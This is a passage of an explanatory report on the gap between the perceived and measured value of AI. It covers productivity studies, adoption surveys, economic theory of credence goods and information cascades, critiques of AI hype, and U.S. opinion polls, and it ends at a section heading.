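# Perceived and Measured Value of AI: How Hype, Marketing and Speculative Investment Affect Adoption

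## Perceived value, measured benefit and adoption: the basic terms

People and firms decide whether to use artificial intelligence (AI) partly on what they believe it will do for them. Most of the AI discussed here is generative AI, meaning programs that write text, computer code or other material on request, such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022. The *perceived value* of such a product is what a user, buyer or investor believes it is worth or does for them. Its *measured benefit* is a gain in time, quality, output or welfare that someone has established by means other than the user's impression. The two often differ. Advertising, pressure at work, free offers and speculative money mainly affect perceived value, so they can spread a product widely whether or not it helps much.

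### The perception gap

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, compared the time people expected a chatbot to save with the time it actually saved on 24 small tasks, such as adding up figures, finding a spelling mistake or writing a thank-you note. They asked 600 American adults how long such tasks would take them alone and with help from either a chatbot or another person. They then used a hidden timer to measure how long 1,001 people, including some from the first group, took to do the tasks, with some randomly assigned to use the chatbot. People expected the chatbot to save 55.7 seconds per task, but the measured saving was 7.5 seconds, which was not statistically significant.

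The *perception gap* is perceived value minus measured benefit on the same scale, here 55.7 − 7.5 = 48.2 seconds per job. It seems to be particular to AI, since people expected a highly intelligent human helper to save them only about 11 seconds. On the easier half of the jobs, the chatbot made people slower, at 70.2 seconds compared with 60.2 without it. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model that newer ones have long surpassed, but a better model would recover only part of the lost time, because writing the request took 48.7 seconds on average, more than half the total. Predictions and timings came from separate samples, so the figures describe a group average, not any one person's error. They are also limited because the participants were crowd workers with little at stake.

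The gap can also be negative. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment (2026)* cites an experiment with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. Participants underestimated how much it had raised their productivity. Someone who has never tried a tool can underrate it even more. A bookkeeper who saw a chatbot get a sum wrong in 2023 and has not used one since may lose hours every week as a result, and nobody will measure that loss.

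Most claims about perceived value rest on *self-report*, a person's own estimate of, for example, the time a tool saved them. These estimates can vary widely for the same tool. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*, a 2025 study of software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the notes, one clinician reported saving 15 minutes a day and another "far less" than expected. Self-reports can also differ from records because the two measure different things. Physicians in a European health system reported much longer documentation times than the software logged for editing notes, which *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* attributes partly to their counting prescriptions and referrals as documentation. Earlier research found that health professionals overestimated documentation time by as much as double, though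 their estimates correlated moderately with the real times. Self-reports may therefore distinguish heavy users from light ones even when the number of minutes is wrong.

### What counts as a measured benefit

Time saved on a task does not by itself show how much AI helped, because a worker can save time by letting errors through. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who get the same AI draft of a brief that takes ninety minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft against its sources, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft, skips the checks and finishes in six. The second analyst leaves 28 minutes of work, and possibly much more, to whoever finds the errors.

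Lijo therefore proposes measuring two things on the finished work. The first is the share of time saved, 1 − (mean time with the tool ÷ mean time without it). The second is the excess of escaped defects, which is the probability that the delivered work contains an error when people use the tool, minus the same probability when they do not. If a tool saves time but lets more errors through, dividing the minutes saved per task by this excess gives the break-even time for dealing with an error later. For example, a tool that saves 18 minutes a task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks saves time overall only if an error takes less than 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes to deal with.

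This accounting also suggests how a perception gap can reinforce itself. In Lijo's mathematical model of checking, a worker who believes the AI makes a tenth as many errors as it does will check its work too little. With the model's example values, this worker appears about 12 minutes faster per task than a well-informed colleague but takes 33.5 minutes longer once the time lost to the extra errors is counted. These figures are predictions, and Lijo tested the model only on AI reviewers, not on people.

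Measuring a benefit also requires a comparison. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening*, a 2025 review, describes a study of 3,442 physicians in which users of AI note-taking cut their time on notes from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes a visit. Over the same period, colleagues without the tool went from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes. Subtracting their reduction leaves a gain of about 12 seconds a visit.

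The clearest comparison comes from a *randomized controlled trial*, an experiment that assigns people or tasks by chance to have a tool or not, so that researchers can attribute the difference in results to the tool. Even a trial can suffer a *selection effect*, a distortion caused by differences between the people or tasks studied and those left out. The research group METR, which tests what AI systems can do, reported in February 2026 that more software developers were declining to join its repeat of an earlier trial because they did not want to work without AI (METR, 2026). AI probably helped these developers most, so the trial probably understated the gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which further changed the mix of volunteers.

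### From the task to the economy

Researchers can measure benefit for a task, a person, a firm or an economy. A gain at one level may not appear at the next.

A large time saving on one task can be a much smaller saving for the person doing it, partly because the task is only a share of their work. If a task takes up a fifth of someone's week, a tool that halves the time it takes frees a tenth of the week. Even within one task, the time spent instructing the AI, waiting for it and checking its output limits the gain. If a ninety-minute job still needs thirty minutes of this, no model can make it more than three times faster.

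People also change which tasks they do. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, while the median answers on the value of the work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR explains that some tasks take so little effort with AI that people do ones they would once have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard for data that matters little to the project. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, so a selection effect may well have skewed these figures too. Saving time on tasks also doesn't necessarily shorten the working day. *The goal can't simply be AI usage* (Moore, 2026) describes a report that people who use AI work up to 90 minutes longer each day, which could mean that AI creates work or that the busiest people turn to it.

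Time that one worker saves with AI can become extra work for a colleague, so individual savings may not become savings for the firm. The technology newsletter Platformer summarizes a study by the software company Workday in which long reviews of AI-written material offset much of the time employees said they had saved. Platformer adds that executives often hand AI-generated work to subordinates who must correct it. Software development has a similar problem. According to a 2026 article from the publisher O'Reilly, developers now write more code than ever, but the share of successful builds (the automatic steps that assemble and test new code) has fallen to 70.8 percent, a five-year low, and less of the code reaches production.

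Several theoretical papers try to explain when this happens. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), the gain from automating a step depends on the steps next to it in the workflow, so a firm cannot simply add up the savings from each task AI can do. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) distinguishes a task's technical difficulty from its organizational difficulty, and warns that better models may bring limited gains if they improve only on the technical side. *Position* (2026) lists other possible obstacles, including workers' skills, how they learn, and their incentives to use the tool. These papers propose mechanisms but do not establish how large the loss is. Managers recognize the pattern of individuals reporting gains that the company cannot find. "Almost every company's had this experience," the workplace consultant Brian Elliott told Peck (2026) in *AI's anti-change agents*.

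One firm's gain from AI can come at another's expense, leaving the economy no better off. An architecture practice that uses AI to write better bids may win contracts from a rival without increasing the number of buildings. *The Innovation Tax* (2026), a study of American banks, cites further reasons for caution about economy-wide gains: workers move to other tasks, prices and wages adjust, and statisticians struggle to measure the result. Economists faced the same puzzle with computers in the 1980s and named it the productivity paradox. How firms organize themselves seems to matter a great deal. *The Innovation Tax* cites research from 2000 in which firms that combined computers with decentralized decision-making had productivity gains three to five times larger than firms that only bought the computers.

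### Adoption, intensity and benefit

*Adoption* means starting to use or pay for a product. It does not measure intensity (how much people use the product) or benefit.

Suppose ten firms have 100 workers each, and some staff in seven of them use a chatbot. A survey can truthfully report that 70 percent of the firms use AI. If 45 workers in each of the seven use it for four hours a week and the rest never do, average use is 1.8 hours a week per worker in those seven firms and under 1.3 hours across all ten. None of these figures measures whether the chatbot helped.

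The numbers in the example are invented, but real ones look similar. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026 and found that 55 percent of workers did not use AI for their work even once a month. A third of workers used it at least monthly and said it saved them an hour or more a week. Only 9 percent reported saving eight hours or more, and they accounted for over half of all the hours saved. An average would hide how unevenly these savings are spread, and all the figures are self-reported. Use also varies widely between firms. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) cites field data on companies that were introducing generative AI, where average rates of actual use ranged from 6.3 percent to 75 percent.

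People also misjudge how much they use AI. Yu and colleagues let participants choose whether to use a chatbot. Those who only predicted their choice said they would use it on 33 percent of the tasks, while those who did the tasks used it on 47 percent.

Companies can count use more exactly in *tokens*, the units of text that AI providers count to bill customers. A token is about three-quarters of an English word. But tokens measure only how much a firm consumes, so a large bill can reflect useful work or waste. At a dinner Peck attended, a personnel executive described inheriting a $10 million AI bill with no clear explanation of the value it had created.

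### What AI can do in December 2026

AI models have improved very quickly. METR measures their ability by *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in a skilled person's working hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the best public models have a time horizon of up to 27 hours on tasks, mostly in software, whose answers a machine can check. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour. These models work as *agents*, programs that carry out multi-step jobs without a person directing each step, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

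Specialists have underrated this progress too. In January, Cotra guessed that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, after one new model's time horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, Cotra called that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The 12-hour estimate was rough, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours, but by November models had passed 24 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

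Benchmarks, which are standardized tests for AI, overstate how well models do everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projections from benchmark scores with internal data from OpenAI and Google. For tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time, the projected task length is 33 times the length OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times the length Google observed. Benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and a checkable answer, and much real work has neither, so the dispute is largely about which tasks to count. Naam still calls the capabilities impressive.

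Use has spread almost as fast. OpenAI alone reported more than one billion active users and two million businesses by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Many firms still report only small gains, and 56 percent of the 4,454 chief executives in a survey cited by Platformer said they were getting nothing out of AI.

Low measured gains in firms do not show that the models lack ability. If an agent writes a day's worth of code in an hour but the code then waits two weeks for approval, the customer won't notice the time saved. A firm may also have given the tool to few people, or to people with no use for it, or may have measured an older model. A model's ability to do a task also doesn't show that a firm benefits, since the firm may never use the model for that task.

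### Who gains from a high or a low estimate

Five groups hold beliefs about AI's value that matter, and most of them have a stake in whether that value is judged high or low. The public mainly benefits from an accurate estimate, because people who overestimate AI's value waste time and subscription fees, while those who underestimate it miss out on help they could have had. Some people may still prefer a low estimate because they fear for their jobs.

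Workers can gain from giving a high estimate of how much AI helps them when managers reward enthusiasm. Hale (2026), in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses*, reports that employees exaggerate to their superiors how much AI has helped them, sometimes when it has slowed them down. Workers also have a reason to give a low estimate if they expect that admitting to savings will lead to a higher workload or a layoff.

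Executives who have bought AI have a reason to believe it worked, because their boards are pressing them for results. A recruiter told Peck that some companies are replacing 20 to 30 percent of their leadership teams over AI. Executives who have held off on buying it, perhaps because they fear being liable if an agent makes a mistake with a customer's account, have a reason to doubt the benefits.

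Vendors profit from high estimates, and when gains fail to appear they profit from explanations that don't blame the product. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, named "natural resistance to change within organizations" as an obstacle to growth. This explanation fits much of the evidence on firms, but sellers also have reason to prefer it. Consultants benefit from it too. A head of the firm AlixPartners told Peck that companies trying to work out what to do with AI were bringing in a wave of new business.

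Investors who own shares in AI companies gain when others think highly of the technology, regardless of how well it works in an office, while those who have bet on a fall in the share price or hope to buy more cheaply gain when others doubt it.

### The kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence covers belief, use and benefit together, so it helps to consider several kinds, moving from belief to money. Theory comes first because it explains why a sensible buyer might adopt a product that does not help. Opinion polls, then surveys of executives and workers, show what people believe. Surveys are cheap and broad, but METR warns that respondents have trouble answering complex quantitative questions accurately. Controlled experiments measure gains directly, but they are expensive and cover only the tools available at the time. Experiments on labels and expectations test the effect of belief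 alone. Usage records cover far more people than any trial but are subject to selection effects. Legal cases over advertising establish what sellers promised and whether they could support it. Company accounts and national statistics can show whether the gains appear in financial terms, while investment and share prices reflect what investors expect. Earlier technology booms come last because only their outcomes can yet be compared with what people expected.

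## Theory: why buyers can adopt a product that does not help them

Buyers would not pay for a useless product if they knew in advance what it would do for them. Theories of mistaken adoption therefore start with what buyers can find out, when they can find it out, and what they rely on until then.

### Search, experience and credence goods

In 1970, the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished qualities that a buyer can check before paying from qualities that the buyer can discover only by using the product. Nelson's *Advertising as Information* (1974) gives the style of a dress as an example of the first, a *search quality*, and the taste of a brand of canned tuna as an example of the second, an *experience quality*. Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) added *credence goods*, which buyers cannot judge even after using them. Car repair is the standard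 example, because an owner whose car runs again still does not know whether it needed the new part.

AI products have qualities of all three kinds. Before paying, a buyer can check a chatbot's price and the length of document it accepts, and a free trial lets them check much more. A few days of use show whether a dictation program copes with a Glasgow accent or whether a coding assistant's suggestions run. Legal research, medical advice and summaries of long documents are mostly credence goods, because someone who asks for a summary of a 200-page contract has usually not read it and won't notice a missing clause. How much a buyer can check also depends on their expertise. A programmer who asks an AI to build a small web shop can read the code, while a florist sees only that the shop works and may never learn that it leaks customers' addresses. Time saved is close to a credence quality too,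 since a worker does each job once and never sees how long it would have taken without the AI.

Sellers can exploit this ignorance by doing too little, doing more than the customer needs, or charging for work they did not do (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006). *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, the paper that describes these practices, cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family.

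AI providers can overcharge because customers pay by the token and see only the finished text. A model might produce the word "Damascus" as two tokens, and the provider could bill it as four. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) shows that such padding can earn a provider more than it costs, even if the provider has to publish enough detail for customers to spot implausible bills. The paper also cites research on detecting providers that inflate a model's hidden reasoning or run a cheaper model than the one they bill for. It shows that providers have an incentive to overcharge, but does not accuse any of them of doing so. Charging by the character would remove the incentive to pad.

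Dulleck and Kerschbamer find that competition can keep sellers of credence goods honest only under fairly strict conditions. Customers must be alike and effectively committed to the seller who made the diagnosis. They must also be able to verify which service they received, or the seller must be liable for an inadequate one. AI customers differ widely, and a vendor whose terms exclude responsibility for wrong answers removes the protection of liability.

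Buyers who expect to be cheated may also stay away from a good product. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) reports simulations in which language models played both the expert sellers and their customers. When customers could verify the type of service, none of them approached a seller. Low profits do not show that sellers are honest. *Asymmetric Information*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of an insect repellent too weak for insects to notice. Buyers believe they are getting a bargain, but competition pushes the price down to cost, so the sellers gain nothing from the deception and all the money spent on the repellent is wasted.

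### When advertising is an honest signal

Buyers learn very little from the claims in advertisements for experience goods, since any maker of a stomach remedy can call it the most soothing. Nelson argued in 1974 that the useful information is that the brand advertises at all, because a good product recovers the cost of advertising through repeat purchases and a bad one does not. Milgrom and Roberts formalized the idea in 1986 with a model in which a high or low introductory price can also signal quality, and repeat purchases are again crucial.

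Suppose two firms sell writing assistants for $20 a month, one useful and one useless. Each firm spends $60 on advertising to win a subscriber and $5 a month to serve them, so it earns $15 a month per subscriber before advertising. Subscribers keep the useful assistant for ten months, so its firm earns 10 × 15 − 60 = $90 on each. They cancel the useless one after a month, so its firm loses 60 − 15 = $45 on each. Only the firm with the useful assistant profits from the campaign, so a buyer who sees expensive advertising can reasonably infer that the product is good, even if the advertisement shows nothing but a celebrity.

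Now suppose the products check contracts and no subscriber can tell whether they missed anything. Both products keep their subscribers for ten months and can afford to advertise. If the useless one runs on a cheaper model that costs $1 a month, it earns $130 per subscriber and can outbid its rival for advertising space. Buyers can no longer use an advertising campaign to judge whether a product works.

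Advertising can fail as a signal of quality for experience goods as well. In one of Kihlstrom and Riordan's two models, it can signal quality only if higher quality raises a firm's fixed costs but not the cost of each extra unit. AI only partly meets this condition, because training a better model is a fixed cost but a better model often costs more to run as well. The signalling argument also assumes that whoever decides on renewal has used the product, but a company's purchasing department may renew 5,000 licences without asking the people who use them. Finally, it assumes that the seller must recover its advertising spending from customers, which a start-up using investors' money to gain market share may not need to do for years.

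Evidence on the general idea is mixed. *Brands' quality levels, prices, and advertising outlays* (1996) compared *Consumer Reports* quality ratings with prices and advertising budgets for nearly 200 products. Price tracked quality less closely for innovative goods, a group that would include generative AI. Nelson's own test covered only three issues of *Life* magazine from March 1972, in which six brands advertised that they were the largest in their class and none advertised a lower rank. Nelson took this as a sign that large brands are better buys, but it also shows that sellers expect other people's choices to impress buyers.

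### Information cascades

In an *information cascade*, people copy earlier choices and ignore their own information. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of two neighbouring restaurants, A and B, and 100 diners who initially believe A is very slightly more likely to be better. Ninety-nine of them have a private tip that B is better, but the one whose tip favours A arrives first and goes in. The second diner sees this, reasons that the two tips cancel out, and chooses A because of the initial belief. The third diner learns nothing new from that choice and does the same, and all 100 eat at the worse restaurant.

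In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) calculate how often buyers make the wrong choice when they learn from earlier buyers' choices. In their model, a product is equally likely to be useful or useless, and buyers decide one after another whether to adopt it. Each buyer has a private impression of the product, perhaps from a demonstration, and sees what earlier buyers chose but not how it turned out for them. Buyers adopt the product if they think it more likely than not to be useful, and toss a coin if their evidence is evenly balanced.

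Take a useful product and private impressions that are right 60 percent of the time. The first buyer follows their own impression. The second can work out from the first buyer's choice what that impression was, so the second buyer adopts with confidence if both impressions agree and tosses a coin if they conflict. The possible outcomes are as follows:

- Both adopt, with probability 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.48.
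- Both reject, with probability 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.28.
- They split, with probability 0.24.

After two adoptions, even a third buyer with a bad impression adopts. Two adoptions in a row have a probability of 0.48 if the product is useful and 0.28 if it is useless, so this buyer's estimate that it is useful is (0.48 × 0.4) ÷ (0.48 × 0.4 + 0.28 × 0.6), or 53 percent. The fourth buyer learns nothing from the third's choice and adopts as well. Two rejections set off the opposite cascade. After a split, the evidence cancels and the third buyer is in the same position as the first. The process repeats in pairs until a cascade starts. The cascade is wrong with probability 0.28 ÷ (0.28 + 0.48), or about 37 percent, whether the product is useful or useless. A useless product therefore has about a 37 percent chance of starting a cascade in which every later buyer adopts it.

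| Private impressions that are right | Correct cascade after two buyers | No cascade yet | Wrong cascade after two buyers | Wrong in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48% | 24% | 28% | 37% |
| 70% | 59.5% | 21% | 19.5% | 25% |
| 80% | 72% | 16% | 12% | 14% |

A single buyer who ignored everyone else would be wrong 40 percent of the time, so the crowd hardly improves on one person. If 101 buyers pooled their impressions and went with the majority, they would be wrong only about 2 percent of the time. But after the first few buyers, choices stop revealing those impressions.

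A seller can exploit this cheaply. Suppose the product is useless and the seller pays the first two visible buyers to adopt it. The third buyer assumes these adoptions are genuine, makes the calculation above, and adopts regardless of their own impression of the product, as does everyone after them. The two payments raise the product's chance of taking the market from 37 percent to certainty. The later buyers' only mistake is believing that the first two were unpaid.

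Buyers who suspect fakes are harder to fool. *Observational Learning with Fake Agents* (Poojary and Berry, 2020) assumes that buyers know what share of purchases is fake but not which ones. They therefore give each purchase less weight, but still give refusals full weight because a promoter never refuses. Buyers in this model also follow their own impression when the evidence is balanced, which changes the starting figures slightly. If impressions are right 60 percent of the time, the paper's formulas give a useless product a 31 percent chance of a buying cascade when there are no fakes. A tiny share of fakes lowers this to 26 percent. The chance then climbs unevenly to 50 percent as the share of fakes approaches a third, and drops abruptly to 34 percent just beyond that, because buyers now want to see three purchases in a row instead of two. Paid promotion therefore works best on people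 who do not expect it, which is one reason disclosure matters in the real cases of paid engagement with AI products.

Cascades are also easy to break. The third buyer in the example was only 53 percent sure, and the ten-thousandth is no surer, since nobody after the second has added information. One unfavourable public test, no more reliable than a single buyer's impression, would cut a doubtful buyer's estimate to 43 percent, and people would go back to using their own judgment. If AI adoption were largely a cascade, modest news ought to cause large reversals.

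Economists have objected that real choices reveal more than a yes or no. Chari and Kehoe (2002), in *On the Robustness of Herds*, consider two such objections, that investors choose how much to invest and that they can see market prices. Either change makes herds disappear in the basic model, but Chari and Kehoe show that herds return once investors can choose when to act. AI buyers also choose how much to buy, and a firm that buys 5,000 licences shows more confidence than one that buys five. They also talk to each other about results, which the basic model rules out. Cascades are therefore most plausible where results are hard to see, and credence goods are the clearest case. A graph of rising adoption cannot show whether a cascade occurred, because it would look the same if each buyer had tried the product and liked it.

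### Good reasons to adopt without knowing

Adopting a product that probably doesn't help can be a sound decision if the buyer learns from it. Suppose a firm sees a 30 percent chance that an AI tool for customer support would save it $100,000 a year and a 70 percent chance that it would save nothing. A company-wide licence costs $50,000, so buying one outright loses $20,000 on average. If the firm first runs a $5,000 pilot that reveals whether the tool works, it will buy the licence only if the pilot succeeds, so the pilot is worth 0.3 × (100,000 − 50,000) − 5,000 = $10,000 on average. Economists call the gain from deciding later, with better information, *option value*. On average, seven out of ten such pilots would test a tool that does not help, but all ten firms would count as adopters in a survey.

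The calculation depends on somebody measuring the result. If nobody compares the tool with the old way of working, the firm ends its pilot without knowing whether the tool helps, and its staff have grown used to it. Option value can also favour waiting. AI tools improve quickly, so a firm that signs a three-year contract now gives up the chance to choose a better tool next year.

Competition can push firms to adopt a product even when they know exactly what it does. An architecture practice that loses contracts to a rival's AI-assisted bids has to use AI to win them back. Both firms may end up with the same share of the work as before and the added cost of the software, although each was right to adopt given what the other did. Fear of falling behind also leads firms to adopt when the rival's advantage is imaginary, but that decision is harder to defend.

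Banerjee names two further reasons to follow others. Some things are worth more when other people use them too, as when a shared tool makes it easier to exchange files or hire people who already know it. Managers may also care about their reputations. Banerjee describes a 1990 model by Scharfstein and Stein in which people are rewarded for convincing a superior that they are right, which distorts their choices towards the herd. An executive who wrongly ignores AI stands out more than one who wrongly buys it along with many others, though the firm bears the loss in both cases.

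The management scholar Eric Abrahamson explains the same behaviour in a way that assumes less calculation by buyers. *Management Fashion* (1996) describes management techniques as passing collective beliefs, spread by consultants, management gurus, business schools and the business press. Managers are under pressure to look rational and up to date but often have no clear way of showing which technique works, so they adopt the one that currently makes them look both. Their demand encourages the fashion setters to supply the next one. In a 1991 article, Abrahamson distinguished fashions from *fads*, in which firms copy other firms like themselves. An information cascade resembles a fad, while a fashion comes from people outside the group who make a living by launching it.

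The fashion explanation can be tested, because a fashion should fade when managers tire of it, whether or not the technique works. It would be strong evidence of fashion if firms that measured large gains from AI dropped it as readily as firms that measured none. If firms instead kept or dropped AI according to results, fashion would explain at most the first purchase.

### Promises that attract money

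So far only beliefs about the product have varied, while its quality has been fixed. Sociologists of technology add that beliefs can also change the product. In the 1990s Harro van Lente studied how promises become obligations. Researchers announce that a technology could do something, funders and firms put it on their agendas, and the researchers then have to deliver it. Rivals join in because they don't want to be left out, and money and skilled people move into the field. *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006), by Borup, Brown, Konrad and van Lente, brings this work together and calls expectations *performative*, meaning that they help to bring about the future they describe. Chipmakers, for example, expected the number of components on a chip to double at regular intervals, planned their research around that pace, and largely kept to it for decades.

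Belief in a promise can only partly make it come true, however. Investment can pay for larger models and better engineers, which can make a product work that did not work when it was first promised. But investment cannot make the impossible possible, no matter how many people believe in it, and it does not ensure that a given office has any use for the product. Investors may not mind, since they can also profit by selling their stake to someone more hopeful, a possibility that theories of asset bubbles examine.

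A promise can help to build a technology even if it was dishonest or inaccurate when people made it. The sociology of expectations explains the effects of promises, so it is a poor guide to whether to believe them.

### Could the claims about AI hype be shown false?

*Hype* means public claims and expectations about a technology that go beyond the evidence. Sociologists and philosophers have recently argued that AI depends on it to an unusual degree. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) studies the promise of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can perform any intellectual task a person can. Ordinary hype, the kind the consultancy Gartner charts in its "hype cycle", soon leads to disappointment. *Deep hype* promises a transformation of civilization at some undefined future time, so hardly anyone can check it now and investment can continue.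 The paper lists nine uncertainties that help sustain the promise, including what AGI is, when it will arrive, what people will use it for and how it will make money.

Belsunces Gonçalves quotes several promises about AI that have dates, so it is too strong to call such promises nearly impossible to verify. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2028, and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, expected AGI to begin in 2030. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI agents would soon join the workforce, and in software they have. Other forecasts cannot be tested. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or much later, and no outcome could contradict that. Even when a forecast of AGI has a date, no one can say that it failed without an agreed definition of AGI.

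Belsunces Gonçalves also writes that deep hype attracts money "often without delivering tangible progress". That is false for the systems this money has paid for, as the growth in METR's time horizons since early 2025 shows. The article avoids this objection by treating AGI as speculation separate from today's AI, whose results it accepts. But then every advance counts as ordinary AI and none as a step towards AGI, so no advance could disprove the claim.

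Belsunces Gonçalves also suggests that companies' shifting forecasts often reflect funding cycles and competitive pressure. A researcher could easily test this by collecting dated forecasts and funding rounds and checking whether forecasts become bolder just before a company raises money. If they did not, this part of the argument would fail. But the article counts predictions of both abundance and catastrophe as hype, so the content of a forecast could never count against the broader theory.

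In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue that terms such as "reasoning", "hallucination", "alignment" and "agent" suggest human abilities to the public while keeping a narrow technical sense that experts can fall back on. Polysemy means that a word has several related meanings, and they call this use of it *glosslighting*, from "glossary" and "gaslighting". One of their examples is a well-known paper on "chain-of-thought" prompting, a method of getting a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The paper's text leaves open whether the model is "actually 'reasoning'", but its title states, without quotation marks, that the method elicits reasoning.

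The paper has no data of its own. It defines glosslighting as something speakers can do without meaning to, so evidence about their intentions cannot refute the claim that they do it. That definition fits poorly with the paper's statement that the end goal is to generate hype for the accumulation of capital, which attributes a purpose.

LaCroix and colleagues' claim that these terms lead people to credit AI with abilities it lacks can be tested. An experimenter could describe the same system to two randomly chosen groups, as "an agent that reasons" to one and as "a program that generates text and calls other software in a loop" to the other, then compare each group's guesses about what it can do with its actual performance. The claim would fail if the groups gave the same answers, or if the people who read "agent" guessed more accurately. The second result is a real possibility in 2026. The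 description of the loop is correct, but few readers would gather from it that the program can finish a day's programming, so they might underestimate it. LaCroix and colleagues also cite research showing that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it, which fits their argument but does not show that the vocabulary is the cause.

They also revive a suggestion from the 1970s, when the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained that programmers gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND. He advised them to use a meaningless label such as G0034 and see whether they could still convince anyone that the part did some understanding.

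## Opinion polls: what the public believes AI can do and is worth

Opinion polls are the most direct measure of AI's perceived value. U.S. results look contradictory because more Americans use AI every year, yet most still worry about it.

### Use and concern since 2021

The Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organization, asked 3,488 adults in June 2026 how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. Just over half were more concerned than excited, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent were equally concerned and excited. Pew has asked Americans this question since 2021. The polling company Ipsos has asked adults in about 30 countries about AI products since 2022, including 23,216 people in spring 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics on the field, reports the Ipsos results.

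| Year | US: more concerned than excited | US: more excited than concerned | About 30 countries: AI products make me nervous | About 30 countries: more benefits than drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 18% | | |
| 2022 | 38% | 15% | 39% | 52% |
| 2023 | 52% | 10% | 52% | 54% |
| 2024 | 51% | 11% | 50% | 55% |
| 2025 | 50% | 10% | 52% | 59% |
| 2026 | 52% | 9% | | |

In both series, worry jumped between 2022 and 2023, in the months after ChatGPT's launch, and has hardly changed since. Ipsos changed its set of countries from year to year, so a shift of two or three points in its figures means little. Use has kept growing. *Only 16% of Americans Think AI Will Help Society* (Mitchell, 2026) reports Pew figures showing that 49 percent of Americans now use chatbots at least occasionally, up from 33 percent in 2024. Trust has not clearly fallen, although people often summarize the trend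 as rising use and falling trust. The share of Ipsos respondents who trust that companies using AI will protect their personal data went from 50 percent in 2023 to 48 percent in 2025.

In 2024, 64 percent of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. In June 2026, the Pew Research Center found that this share had risen to 71 percent, while the share expecting more jobs had stayed at 5 percent. But Americans expect AI to make the economy grow faster, according to an October 2026 survey of more than 7,300 adults described in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026). Overall sentiment in that survey was 42 on a scale from 0 to 100.

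Views of AI may also be dividing by party. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) concluded from an earlier survey that AI was not a polarized issue. In September 2026, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The two surveys asked different questions, so they do not prove that opinion has become more polarized.

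Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told Wiblin in 2025 that people are willing to use AI for daily chores but have persistent worries about what it will do to society. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found both attitudes in a May 2026 Elon University poll. While 69 percent of adults thought AI would weaken the bonds between people, most described their own use in generally positive terms, saying, for instance, that a chatbot had taught them something or given better advice than their family might have. But half of users said they felt lazy at least some of the time when using a chatbot, and 39 percent said they were becoming too dependent on it.

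People can use AI and still worry about it. A man who uses a chatbot to write complaint letters can fear that AI will cost his daughter her job as a translator, and giving up the chatbot would not protect her. Adoption has grown while the American public's opinion of AI has not improved, so sellers evidently don't need to change people's opinion of the technology to gain users. National percentages cannot show whether the worried people are the ones who adopted it, since most of the new users may be enthusiasts.

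### How many people use AI

Polls disagree widely on how many people use AI. Rainie and Anderson found that 65 percent of American adults had used a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, in the past week. Pew's figure for people who use chatbots at least occasionally was 16 points lower. The weekly figure should be the smaller one, since anyone who used a chatbot last week also uses one at least occasionally. The polls probably reached different people, and some respondents may have counted the AI answers that appear above search results.

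Figures for 2025 vary just as much. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI* cites a YouGov survey in which 56 percent of adults used AI tools and 28 percent used them at least weekly. In a Pew survey from the same year, which asked about AI of every kind, more than 60 percent said they interacted with AI at least several times a week. Stanford HAI points out that even this may be an undercount, because people may not realize they are using AI in navigation apps or recommendations.

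Changes within one poll are more reliable than comparisons between polls. Elon University's weekly figure rose 13 points from early 2025 to May 2026, and Pew's rose 16 points in two years.

### Wording and the meaning of "AI"

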